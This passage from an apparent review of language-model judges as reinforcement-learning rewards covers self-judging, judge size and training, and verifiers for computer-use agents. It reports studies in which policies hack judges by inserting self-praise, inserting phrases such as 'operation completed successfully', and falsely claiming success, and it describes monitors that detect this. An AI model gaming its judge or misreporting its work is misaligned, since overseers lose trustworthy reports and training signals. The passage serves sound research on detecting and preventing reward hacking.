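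Earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, similarly found that judges tend to rate text they find predictable more highly than people do. A policy that judges itself might therefore reward the attempts it was already most likely to produce. Training would then make those attempts even more likely, whether or not they were right.

Length is another example. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 positions better, even after the researchers controlled for the question, judge, author and the answer's place in the list. Some of the longer answers were probably more complete, so not all of this is bias. But the policy's attempts vary in length, so the subtraction wouldn't remove any undeserved reward for length.

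### Rewarding the answers the model is surest of

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, study what happens when the reward follows the policy's confidence. They mostly examine rewards based on agreement between the policy's answers or on its confidence in them, not on written verdicts. One common method treats the policy's most frequent answer as correct and gives each attempt 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. Another sets each attempt's reward to the fraction of attempts in its group that gave the same answer.

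Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. Of eight attempts, five produce 14, two produce 12 and one produces 15. Under majority voting, each attempt that produced 14 gets an advantage of +0.77, while each that produced 12 gets −1.29. The policy becomes more likely to answer 14, so the majority will probably be larger next time. This self-confirming loop also strengthens the right answer when the majority is right, which is why the method can work.

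Tan and colleagues describe the errors with three measures. Let r be the reward used in training, r* the correct reward, and r̃ the reward the attempt would receive from its own policy's answers alone. Then

reward noise rate = average of |r − r*|

self-feedback bias rate = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

The first measure, the noise rate, is the average size of the error. In the example, five wrong attempts got a reward of 1 instead of 0 and two right ones got 0 instead of 1, so the noise rate is 7/8, or 0.875. The second measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own judgement. For majority voting within one policy, r and r̃ are the same, so this rate is 1 by definition. It is more informative when the reward comes from written verdicts or from several models.

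The third measure, the symmetry-bias rate, describes the direction of the errors. It is the amount of reward wrongly withheld divided by the amount wrongly given, minus the ratio expected if errors were equally common among right and wrong attempts. A negative value means the errors lean towards rewarding mistakes. If an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, the first section's judge, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.25, wrongly rejects 4% of all attempts and wrongly accepts 15%, a ratio of 0.27. The expected ratio is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so the symmetry-bias rate is −0.40.

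The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on synthetic arithmetic problems, starting with correct rewards and then introducing errors. They could separately control the amount of error, its direction and its dependence on the policy. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying the reward to the policy's majority answer helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

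Another experiment used majority voting but corrected some of its errors. Final accuracy was 57.6% without corrections. Correcting 30% of the false positives raised it to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every false negative raised it only to 74.8%. This comparison doesn't hold the number of corrections constant, and most of majority voting's errors are false positives. But together with the controlled experiment, it counts against ByteDance's suggestion that false positives did UI-TARS-2 more good than harm. Arithmetic isn't a perfect test of that suggestion, since a long agent run can contain more useful steps than a short calculation.

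The study also includes one baseline that uses a language model's verdicts, apparently those of the policy itself. These rewards followed the policy's opinion less closely overall, but could still follow it closely on wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy in five settings, with the ensemble method explained below:

| Model and test | Before training | Model's verdicts | Majority vote | Two-model ensemble | Checked answers |
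|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 57.4 | 69.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 25.7 | 13.4 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 48.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

Training on verdicts improved the model in three settings and made it worse in two. In one of those two, accuracy fell by almost half. Majority voting always did better, at least on problems like these, where attempts can be compared by their final answers.

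Training with majority voting made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more consistent and improved its average attempt, but on some problems the model no longer found the right answer in any of eight attempts. Before training, it had at least one right answer among eight attempts on 54.8% of the problems. After training, this fell to 47.1%.

### Using several policies to break the loop

The proposed remedy, RLER, replaces the single policy with an ensemble, usually of two models:

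1. Both policies start from the same model but train on different questions, so their answers begin to diverge.
2. For each question, the method pools their attempts and finds the most common answer.
3. The reward mixes a majority vote with each answer's share of the pool. The more confident the ensemble is, the more weight the vote gets.
4. When confidence is low, fewer attempts with the majority answer enter the update.
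5. After training, the developer merges the policies into one model.

On the mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 37.5% with RLER, compared with 38.9% for training on checked answers. In arithmetic, the gap was 24 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The number of attempts per question stays the same, but training two models at once needs about twice the memory.

RLER works best when the policies make different mistakes. If both are confident in the same wrong answer, the method can't detect the error. On questions where the ensemble's majority was wrong, selecting attempts lowered the noise rate from 65.5% to 50.5%, which still left a lot of error in the rewards. Zhou's panel of judges had a similar weakness.

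The loop can also occur with Zhou's remedy of having the judge answer first, if the judge is the same model as the policy and has the same chance to reason. If the policy answers 14 in 62.5% of its attempts, the judge will probably also answer 14 about 62.5% of the time, and whenever it does, it will accept every attempt that says 14. Averaged over many verdicts, each answer is then rewarded in proportion to its share of the group. Zhou's judge avoided this because it could work through the problem and the policy couldn't. A developer using this method should therefore give the judge something the policy lacks, such as more time to reason or access to the final state of the website.

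### Learning to praise one's own work

A policy can also raise its reward by telling the judge that its work is good. Wang and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding a bias. A separate judge scored each answer against a rubric, and the policy received an extra 0.5 whenever its answer explicitly praised itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and, in a second run, on medical questions.

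The policy learned to exploit the bonus for self-praise in both runs, but only after 478 steps in the first and 460 in the second. It exploited a bonus for certain words much sooner, at steps 116 and 91. Early in training, answers containing self-praise were less likely to be good, so the reward for quality probably discouraged self-praise. A developer who stopped checking after 300 steps would not have seen the policy exploit the self-praise bonus.

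On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with ordinary training but fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. On an instruction-following test, it rose from 31.7 to 33.3 with ordinary training but fell to 23.7 with the bonus. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following run scored higher than the ordinary one, 10.5 to 8.5. A developer who evaluates the policy only with another language model could therefore miss the damage.

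The cancellation argument helps explain how self-praise spreads. If one of eight answers praises itself, its reward rises by 0.5 and the group average by only 0.06, so it gains about 0.44 over the average. Once all eight praise themselves, they all get the bonus, and the judge's bias no longer affects the advantages. Training then neither encourages nor discourages self-praise, so the habit can persist.

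The experiment shows how a policy responds to such a bonus, but not how often judges give one. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a case in which nobody added the bonus deliberately. The team trained a policy to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a command. A language-model judge scored each prediction on five criteria. The policy began to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the predicted output, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The team doesn't say that the policy was its own judge.

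The team used three defences:

- For some tasks, a program checks the prediction and gives a reward that praise can't change. This part has a weight of one tenth.
- The judge's instructions separate content that has one correct form from content that can vary. The judge scores the first kind by exact match, so praise there earns nothing.
- A program extracts the predicted output, and the judge never sees the policy's reasoning.

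*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that its solutions to the training problems were effective but does not measure these three separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributed or whether one would have been enough.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that detects the problem from the training logs. It compares early answers with late ones and looks for habits that have spread among the highly rated answers. It isn't told which bias the researchers added. Its best version dated the start of self-praise to steps 482 and 454, close to the reference steps of 478 and 460. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases of reward hacking. The agent doesn't repair anything, but it could help a developer decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to return to.

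An agent that operates websites could praise itself by falsely reporting success. After unticking the newsletter box, it might write "I have saved the change and confirmed that it took effect". If that sentence makes the judge more likely to pass the run, training will reinforce it whether or not the agent pressed "Save". This can happen even if the agent and its judge don't share weights.

A developer could copy the third defence and remove the agent's reasoning and closing report from what the judge reads, but on some tasks this would remove too much. UI-TARS-2's judge relied on the text for everything before the last five screenshots. If the task is to find the cheapest flight, the closing report also contains the answer. A better approach would keep the answer, remove the agent's claims about its own success and choose screenshots that show the important actions, including early ones.

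## Same size or larger: what a stronger judge buys

A developer who distrusts self-judging can use a larger model as the judge. The larger model doesn't share the policy's weights and is probably also better at judging, so any improvement could come from either difference. If shared weights are the problem, a different model of the same size should help. If the problem is that the judge is weak, the developer could keep the policy's own model as the judge and train it to judge better. Three studies from late 2026 help to separate these explanations, although none directly compares a policy's own verdicts with those of an equally accurate separate model.

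### How soon hacking starts and how deep it goes

Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. A separate, frozen judge model scored each answer without seeing a reference answer. It could reply only "Yes" or "No", with no written reasoning, and the reward depended on how much more likely "Yes" was than "No". Wang tested 12 judge-policy pairings, using eight judges from several model families.

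Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality by its *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the pass mark moves. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Unlike discrimination, which describes a judge at one pass mark, AUC covers all pass marks. The judges scored the policy's own answers, so the same judge has a slightly different AUC with each policy.

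To track hacking, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and then kept it fixed. The fooled fraction, h, is the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the FPR before training. With the 7B Qwen judge and the smaller policy, FPR rose from 0.161 to 0.47, so h was 0.309 / 0.839 ≈ 0.37. In the table, onset is the training step at which h reached 0.3, and the plateau is the average h over steps 101 to 150.

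| Judge | Policy | Judge size ÷ policy size | AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
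| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 3.0 | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.4 | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |

Hacking plateaued lower with better judges. The rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge also had the lower plateau. Size predicts the plateau poorly across families, though, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy.

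Only the last row pairs a judge and policy of equal size. The judge is the policy's instruction-tuned counterpart, so this is the closest the experiment comes to self-judging, and the policy fooled it almost completely. But the same judge did no better against a policy a third of its size, and neither did OLMo-2-1B, which is unrelated to the policy. The best of the larger judges came from the policy's own family. These results suggest that a judge's weakness matters more than whether it is related to the policy, although with plateaus so close to 1, being related could hardly have made things worse. Zhou's Llama judge, which left a smaller gap than self-judging, was also larger and stricter than the policy's own model.

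Another possibility is that the judge's lead over the policy matters, and not its quality as such. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* makes a claim of this kind, that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The 3B Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7B judge has a gap of 1.49 over the larger one. If the gap set the pace, hacking should have started no sooner in the first pairing. It started 2.6 times sooner and went about twice as deep. A second pair of pairings, also chosen in advance, pointed the same way.

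Across all 12 pairings, neither the gap nor AUC clearly predicted onset. The gap's correlation with onset was 0.15 (interval −0.52 to 0.72), and AUC's was 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92). Wang also warns that the two measures can't be formally separated with these data. With two policies, the gap is logit(AUC) minus one of two constants, so the measures are closely related by construction. The difference between their correlations with the plateau was −0.38 (−0.95 to 0.00). The 12 pairings also share judges and policies, so even the interval around −0.69 is too narrow. The one judge smaller than its policy solved nearly as many problems as the policy did, so these pairings don't cleanly test a judge that is weaker than the policy.

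A better judge mostly prevented damage. After 150 steps with the 7B Qwen judge, the policies solved 33% and 61% of the test problems, the same as at the start. With the 1.5B judge, they fell to 9% and 43%. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy. Rewards based on the correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could have improved more than it did with any of the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points from those rewards, which isn't clearly different from zero.

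These accuracies were measured with the policy always choosing the most probable next token. When answers were sampled instead, the larger policy gained 23 points in 50 steps with the 3B judge. Wang attributes most of this gain to *sharpening*, in which the samples concentrate on answers that were already the most probable. Sharpening adds no new ability, but it would still make an agent that acts by sampling more reliable, at least until hacking reverses the gain.

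The judges were not trained to judge, and Wang limits the finding about AUC to such judges. Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues in which more accurate mathematical verifiers could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning. UI-TARS-2, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained as judges, so the finding may not hold for them.

### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train their judges, and used them to teach Qwen3 policies to write short stories. Stories have no answer key, so the researchers built a substitute:

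1. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story got more votes. This "Gold" evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. Gold labelled further pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges on its labels.
3. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt. A smaller judge chose between them in both orders, and DPO made the preferred story more probable.
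4. Gold compared stories from different stages of training, which gave each stage an Elo rating. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

The researchers varied the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with a 4B policy, and the policy from 0.6 to 8 billion with a 4B judge. Each setting used two kinds of judge. An *Answer-Only* judge learned by imitation to write its choice immediately. A *Thinking* judge wrote out its reasoning first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching Gold's choice. The table shows some of the results, averaging each run's five highest ratings:

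| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

Using a judge larger than the policy helped. Moving from a 4B to a 14B Answer-Only judge added 163 points, enough for Gold to prefer the new policy's stories about 72% of the time. With the 14B judge, the 4B policy came close to the 8B policy trained with a 4B judge. This is attractive to developers because they can discard a large judge after training but have to run a large policy every time someone uses it. With Thinking judges, going beyond 8B brought no further gain.

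The same study also tested the effect of training the judge while keeping its size and origin fixed. The untrained judge was a Qwen3-4B model and the policy was a 4B model from the same series, so this appears to be self-judging with a frozen copy. With an Answer-Only judge, the policy's best rating was 476 when the judge was untrained and 961 when it had first been trained on Gold's labels. With a Thinking judge, the rise was smaller, from 542 to 803, and by step 460 the policy with the trained judge had dropped to 501, below the one with the untrained judge. These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

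So training a model to judge can help a lot even when its size stays the same, which supports ByteDance's decision to train UI-TARS-2 as a judge. But Gold both supplied the labels and rated the results. The trained judges had learned Gold's preferences, and larger judges had probably learned them more precisely, so some of these gains may mean little to a human reader. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B Answer-Only judge, Gold rated the policy highly at its peak even though 94% of its stories had the same opening line.

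### Better on the test, worse as a reward

At every size, Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than Answer-Only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when used as rewards, Answer-Only judges led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and the exception was the setting with the smallest policy. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points. Raychev and colleagues could distinguish the peak difference from zero in five of the settings, but they computed their intervals by resampling comparisons, not by repeating training runs.

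Policies trained with Thinking judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for Answer-Only. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the Thinking judge's rating of the policy kept rising while Gold's rating dropped from 803 to 501. With a 4B Thinking judge, larger policies peaked earlier, at around step 130 for the 8B policy and step 320 for the 4B one. This fits the idea that a more capable policy exploits a given judge sooner, but with the Answer-Only judge, larger policies simply did better.

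Training the judge for longer didn't always help either. A Thinking judge worked better as a reward after 250 steps than after 300, even though its test accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%.

Raychev and colleagues offer several possible reasons without settling on one. GRPO rewarded the Thinking judges only for their final choice, so they may have learned reasoning that worked on human-written stories but failed on the policy's increasingly unusual ones. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

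Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters. For a pair of stories, let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one. Reversing the verdict changes the gradient of the DPO loss by β∇Δ, which is different for every pair. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs can therefore move the policy in different directions. The training code also drops pairs when the judge's choices in the two orders cancel out, so the set of training pairs depends on the judge too.

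The result might even come from Gold, which is itself an Answer-Only judge and may share biases unrelated to writing quality with the smaller Answer-Only judges. The researchers had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks. It chose the Answer-Only side in 42 pairs (52.5%), which is consistent with no difference. The results still support a narrower conclusion, that a higher score on fixed pairs didn't guarantee a better result, even under the evaluator that had defined the score.

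### What a policy inherits from its judge

The factual questions that Yue and Vance used are a better test than stories of what a policy learns from its judge, because a judge can be wrong about a fact in a way that the gold standard can't be wrong about a story. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, got a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only if the judge is more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

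At the ordinary pass mark of 0.5, judges about the same size as the policy accepted many wrong answers, and the policy learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the pass mark. In the strictest case, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The table shows scores on new PopQA questions, where 100 means every answer was right and "I don't know" earns 50. The last two columns show how many capitals of former states the policy could name before training but refused to name afterwards.

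| Source of reward | Score, Qwen | Score, Llama | Refused, Qwen | Refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown the answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained policy's most common answer | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary pass mark | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
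| Qwen3.5-9B, strictest pass mark | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

Sonnet, which is far stronger than the policies, worked about as well as the answer key as a source of reward, but the policies gained little knowledge from either. As a baseline, Yue and Vance had the untrained policy answer each new question 32 times and abstain where its answers agreed least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. On average over three datasets, training with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this baseline, and training with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher. After allowing for the changes that training on the policy's own most common answers also produces, Yue and Vance estimate that the judge's knowledge corrects about one answer in a hundred.

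A reward can only select among answers the policy already gives. Facts are an extreme case, because a policy can't work out the capital of a country by practising. But an agent on a website can find the "Save" button by trying things, and a judge that recognises that a setting was saved would then reinforce the discovery. A knowledgeable judge could well help more on such tasks than on factual questions.

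Errors about a whole kind of question did pass from judge to policy. A single strict judge was enough to make a policy stop answering questions about the capitals of former states, as the majority vote had done. Qwen3.5-9B at its strictest pass mark rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct training answers about these capitals, and Llama then answered "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about them. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

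To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, they copied a judge's rejections into a fixed table and edited only those twelve entries. The table accepted about as many answers as the answer key would. Llama refused 5% of former-state capitals on new questions when the table accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve. At the strictest pass mark, Llama also refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

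A developer would struggle to see this in the usual statistics. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, and policies trained with equally strict random rejections withheld 26.6. The judges changed which answers the policies withheld, but the total stayed about the same.

The judge's lack of knowledge only partly explains why it rejected correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the strictest pass mark was about 0.98. On another set of questions, it rejected some correct answers even though it could answer most of those questions itself. Its scores were slightly lower for unfamiliar kinds of question, which was enough to put correct answers below the high pass mark.

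The jury of five judges had this blind spot even though it separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. Its AUC was 0.96 on Qwen's answers and 0.90 on Llama's, while single judges reached at most 0.94 and 0.87. Voting couldn't correct errors that the judges shared. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

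The jury's higher AUC might have helped at a looser pass mark. When Yue and Vance set the jury to accept as many wrong answers as single judges did at a moderate pass mark, it rejected only two of the twelve former-state answers for one policy and four for the other, while single judges rejected four to eight. They didn't train a policy with this version of the jury. Sonnet may have succeeded for a similar reason, since it could separate right answers from wrong ones at its default setting, without a strict pass mark. Qwen3.5-9B, when shown the correct answer, was also harmless at its default setting, but at the strictest pass mark it still made Llama lose more former-state capitals than present-day ones. The gap was 22 points larger than random rejections of the same strictness would cause.

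One benefit of a stronger judge, then, is that a developer can stop it from accepting wrong answers without making it reject as many right ones as a weaker judge would. It is unclear how far this applies to agents. Yue and Vance studied only short answers, apart from one attempt at a more open task, where the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

### How far to trust a judge's test score

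A test score can overstate a judge's accuracy even before any policy learns to exploit the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes tuning the instructions of a judge that rates code quality. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but with the same instructions they matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

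These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the first 12 still matched, the judge got only 16 of the other 39 right, or 41%. Some of the drop probably came from tuning too closely to the small sample. But 15 examples give a very rough estimate, with an interval from about 55% to 93%. The labels also differ, because engineers rated the original 15 and another model, calibrated on those ratings, labeled the other 39. In some cases where the judge disagreed with that model, a person may have sided with the judge. Wahi used the judge to improve prompts, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning, but the problem of choosing a judge is the same.

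Even with a large enough sample, the choice of examples used to test a judge matters. Wang measured AUC on answers from the policy about to be trained, which gave a useful forecast. A formula fitted to the first eight pairings predicted the plateaus of three new judges with an average error of about 0.10 and put them in the right order, though a random guess would do the latter one time in six. Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on stories written by people, and it ranked the two kinds of judge in the wrong order in most settings. The studies differ in many other ways, but a developer who can afford a few hundred human labels should probably use them on the policy's own recent attempts.

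Even then, a developer can't tell from one average that nearly all of a judge's rejections fall on one kind of task. Yue and Vance suggest a check that needs no labels. Before training, the developer collects the answers that the policy gives almost every time, has the judge score them, and counts the rejections by kind of question. Most of these answers are right (92% for Llama on their training questions), so if the judge rejects most of them for one kind of question, the policy is likely to abandon that kind.

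The same check won't find failures that the judge would wrongly accept but the policy hasn't yet produced. Catching those still takes new human labels as training proceeds, even when the judge is fifteen times the policy's size.

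## Separate judges for computer-use agents

Most of the evidence about separate judges so far comes from short answers and stories. For computer-use agents, several research groups released test sets for judges in 2026, and one group trained the same policies with different judges and with rule-based rewards. None of these groups set out to test self-judging, but their results give an idea of how well separate judges work, and of how well an untrained model about the size of a small policy judges computer-use runs.

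### Finding the decisive screenshot

A run may last a hundred steps, and the evidence that shows whether it succeeded may be one line of text in one screenshot. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether other screenshots distract a judge from that evidence. They collected 123 runs that a judge could assess from a single screenshot, always included that screenshot in the input, and added others from the same run. The judge was the CUAJudge method (Xue and colleagues, 2026) running on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. In this test, it read all the screenshots at once.

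The judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61 as screenshots accumulated in its input. Precision dropped from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge was accepting more failed runs. Noise images that took up the same number of tokens didn't lower F1, which suggests that the drop came from the content of the extra screenshots rather than the length of the input.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they gave judges between one and 16 of a run's final screenshots. Accuracy varied by two or three points, with no trend. But they didn't guarantee that the input included the decisive screenshot, so an extra screenshot could supply missing evidence as well as distract the judge, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Their judges also read a text record of every step. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while choosing different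 screenshots changed it by less than half a point.

The text record can also contain an agent's false claims of success. In about two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task, which Sun and colleagues attribute to judges relying on the agent's own account. But most of the text's value came from the list of actions. Removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so a developer could probably withhold it from the judge without losing much accuracy. The Qwen team withheld the reasoning when its policy learned to praise itself.

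### How often judges accept failures

Sun and colleagues built their OSReward benchmark from 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, by agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers examined the quarter of runs on which the three disagreed. In the end, 43% of the runs were labelled successful. The researchers then had 27 models judge every run from the full text record and the last five screenshots, the same inputs ByteDance gave UI-TARS-2's judge.

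The benchmark includes a hard subset of 284 runs, mostly ones that had divided the annotators. About 70% of these runs failed. The table shows the results for some of the models, along with two judges called OS-Shepherd that Sun and colleagues trained themselves:

| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Accuracy, hard | TPR, hard | FPR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91% | 11% | 69.7% | 70% | 30% |
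| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73% | 8% | 63.0% | 30% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 100% | 40% | 36.2% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 99% | 40% | 39.4% | 98% | 86% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 87% | 14% | 60.2% | 66% | 42% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85% | 14% | 62.7% | 69% | 40% |

Qwen3-VL-8B almost never rejected a success, but it accepted 40% of all failures and 92% of the hard ones. At its overall error rates, if it judged a policy that succeeds in 30% of its runs, nearly half of the runs it accepted would be failures. The runs it judged came from a mix of agents, so these results don't measure self-judging directly. But people also train Qwen3-VL-8B as an agent, and a developer who used a copy without that training as the judge should expect similar error rates.

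On the hard subset, a judge that rejected every run would score 69.7% accuracy, the same as Opus 4.8, so discrimination is more informative than accuracy. Discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.40 for Opus 4.8 and from 0.71 to 0.29 for OS-Shepherd-35B.

The hard subset also makes a judge look worse than it would on ordinary runs, because the researchers chose difficult runs. But Zhou's mathematics experiment showed that training tends to remove the failures a judge catches and keep the ones it accepts, so a policy's failures could become more like those in the hard subset during training.

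OS-Shepherd shows how much training can improve a judge of fixed size. Sun and colleagues had several strong models judge a large pool of runs and kept only the runs on which nearly all the verdicts agreed. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 96,600 examples from this pool, then applied GRPO to about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that the agent had presented as successes. The share of failures the model accepted fell from 40% to 14%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 1% to 13%. The 35-billion-parameter version was about as good after training. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, because the reinforcement-learning stage mainly made the judge stricter and left its overall ability to tell successes from failures about the same.

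Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't remove the errors that judges share. Sun and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.73 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.71 for pairs from different families. A majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by only about a point.

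The false-positive rate of eight judges rose from 0.20 to 0.37 on runs from the OSWorld benchmark with more than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues say this is because the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task was completed.

### Checking one condition at a time

One way to cope with a long record is to divide the judgment into smaller questions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, that works roughly as follows:

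1. It reads the task, without the run, and writes a list of separate criteria for success.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots and scores the criteria, giving the screenshots precedence over the agent's claims.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.
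5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The first step is a version of the commitment Zhou suggested for open-ended work. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote and scored the criteria in a single step, it tailored them to what the agent had done. They also score the agent's conduct separately from the result. An agent that does everything right until it reaches a login wall gets a good score for conduct, but the task still counts as a failure.

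Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of runs with human labels for both conduct and result. The verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failures, compared with at least 22% for the earlier judge WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager, another earlier judge. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues attribute these results to the combined effect of their design choices. But the Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, while the standard versions of the other two use the older o4-mini and GPT-4o, so the models may explain part of the difference from those versions.

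In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the run into milestones, such as opening the account settings. One agent picks out the milestones, and a second checks each one against the screenshots before and after the step. A third reviews the list and can send it back. In the newsletter example, it might do so because no milestone covers the "Save" button, so nothing confirms that the final state was saved. A fourth agent gives the verdict.

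OS-Themis is designed to keep false acceptances low, even if that means some false rejections. Li and colleagues argue that this tradeoff improves training, which fits what Tan and colleagues found in arithmetic. OS-Themis was 7.7 points more accurate, averaged over the models tested, than ZeroGUI, a simpler method that showed the judge only the last two screenshots. Using OS-Themis as the training reward improved performance on the AndroidWorld benchmark by 10.3%.

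These judges all work from a record of the run. If no screenshot shows whether the agent saved the newsletter setting, reading the record more carefully won't help. A judge could instead return to the website, reload the page and check the setting. Wan and colleagues mention two systems that probe the live environment after a run, ProRe and VAGEN, which Cui, Huang and colleagues published in 2026. Such a check gives the judge evidence that the agent may never have collected, so it could help self-judging too.

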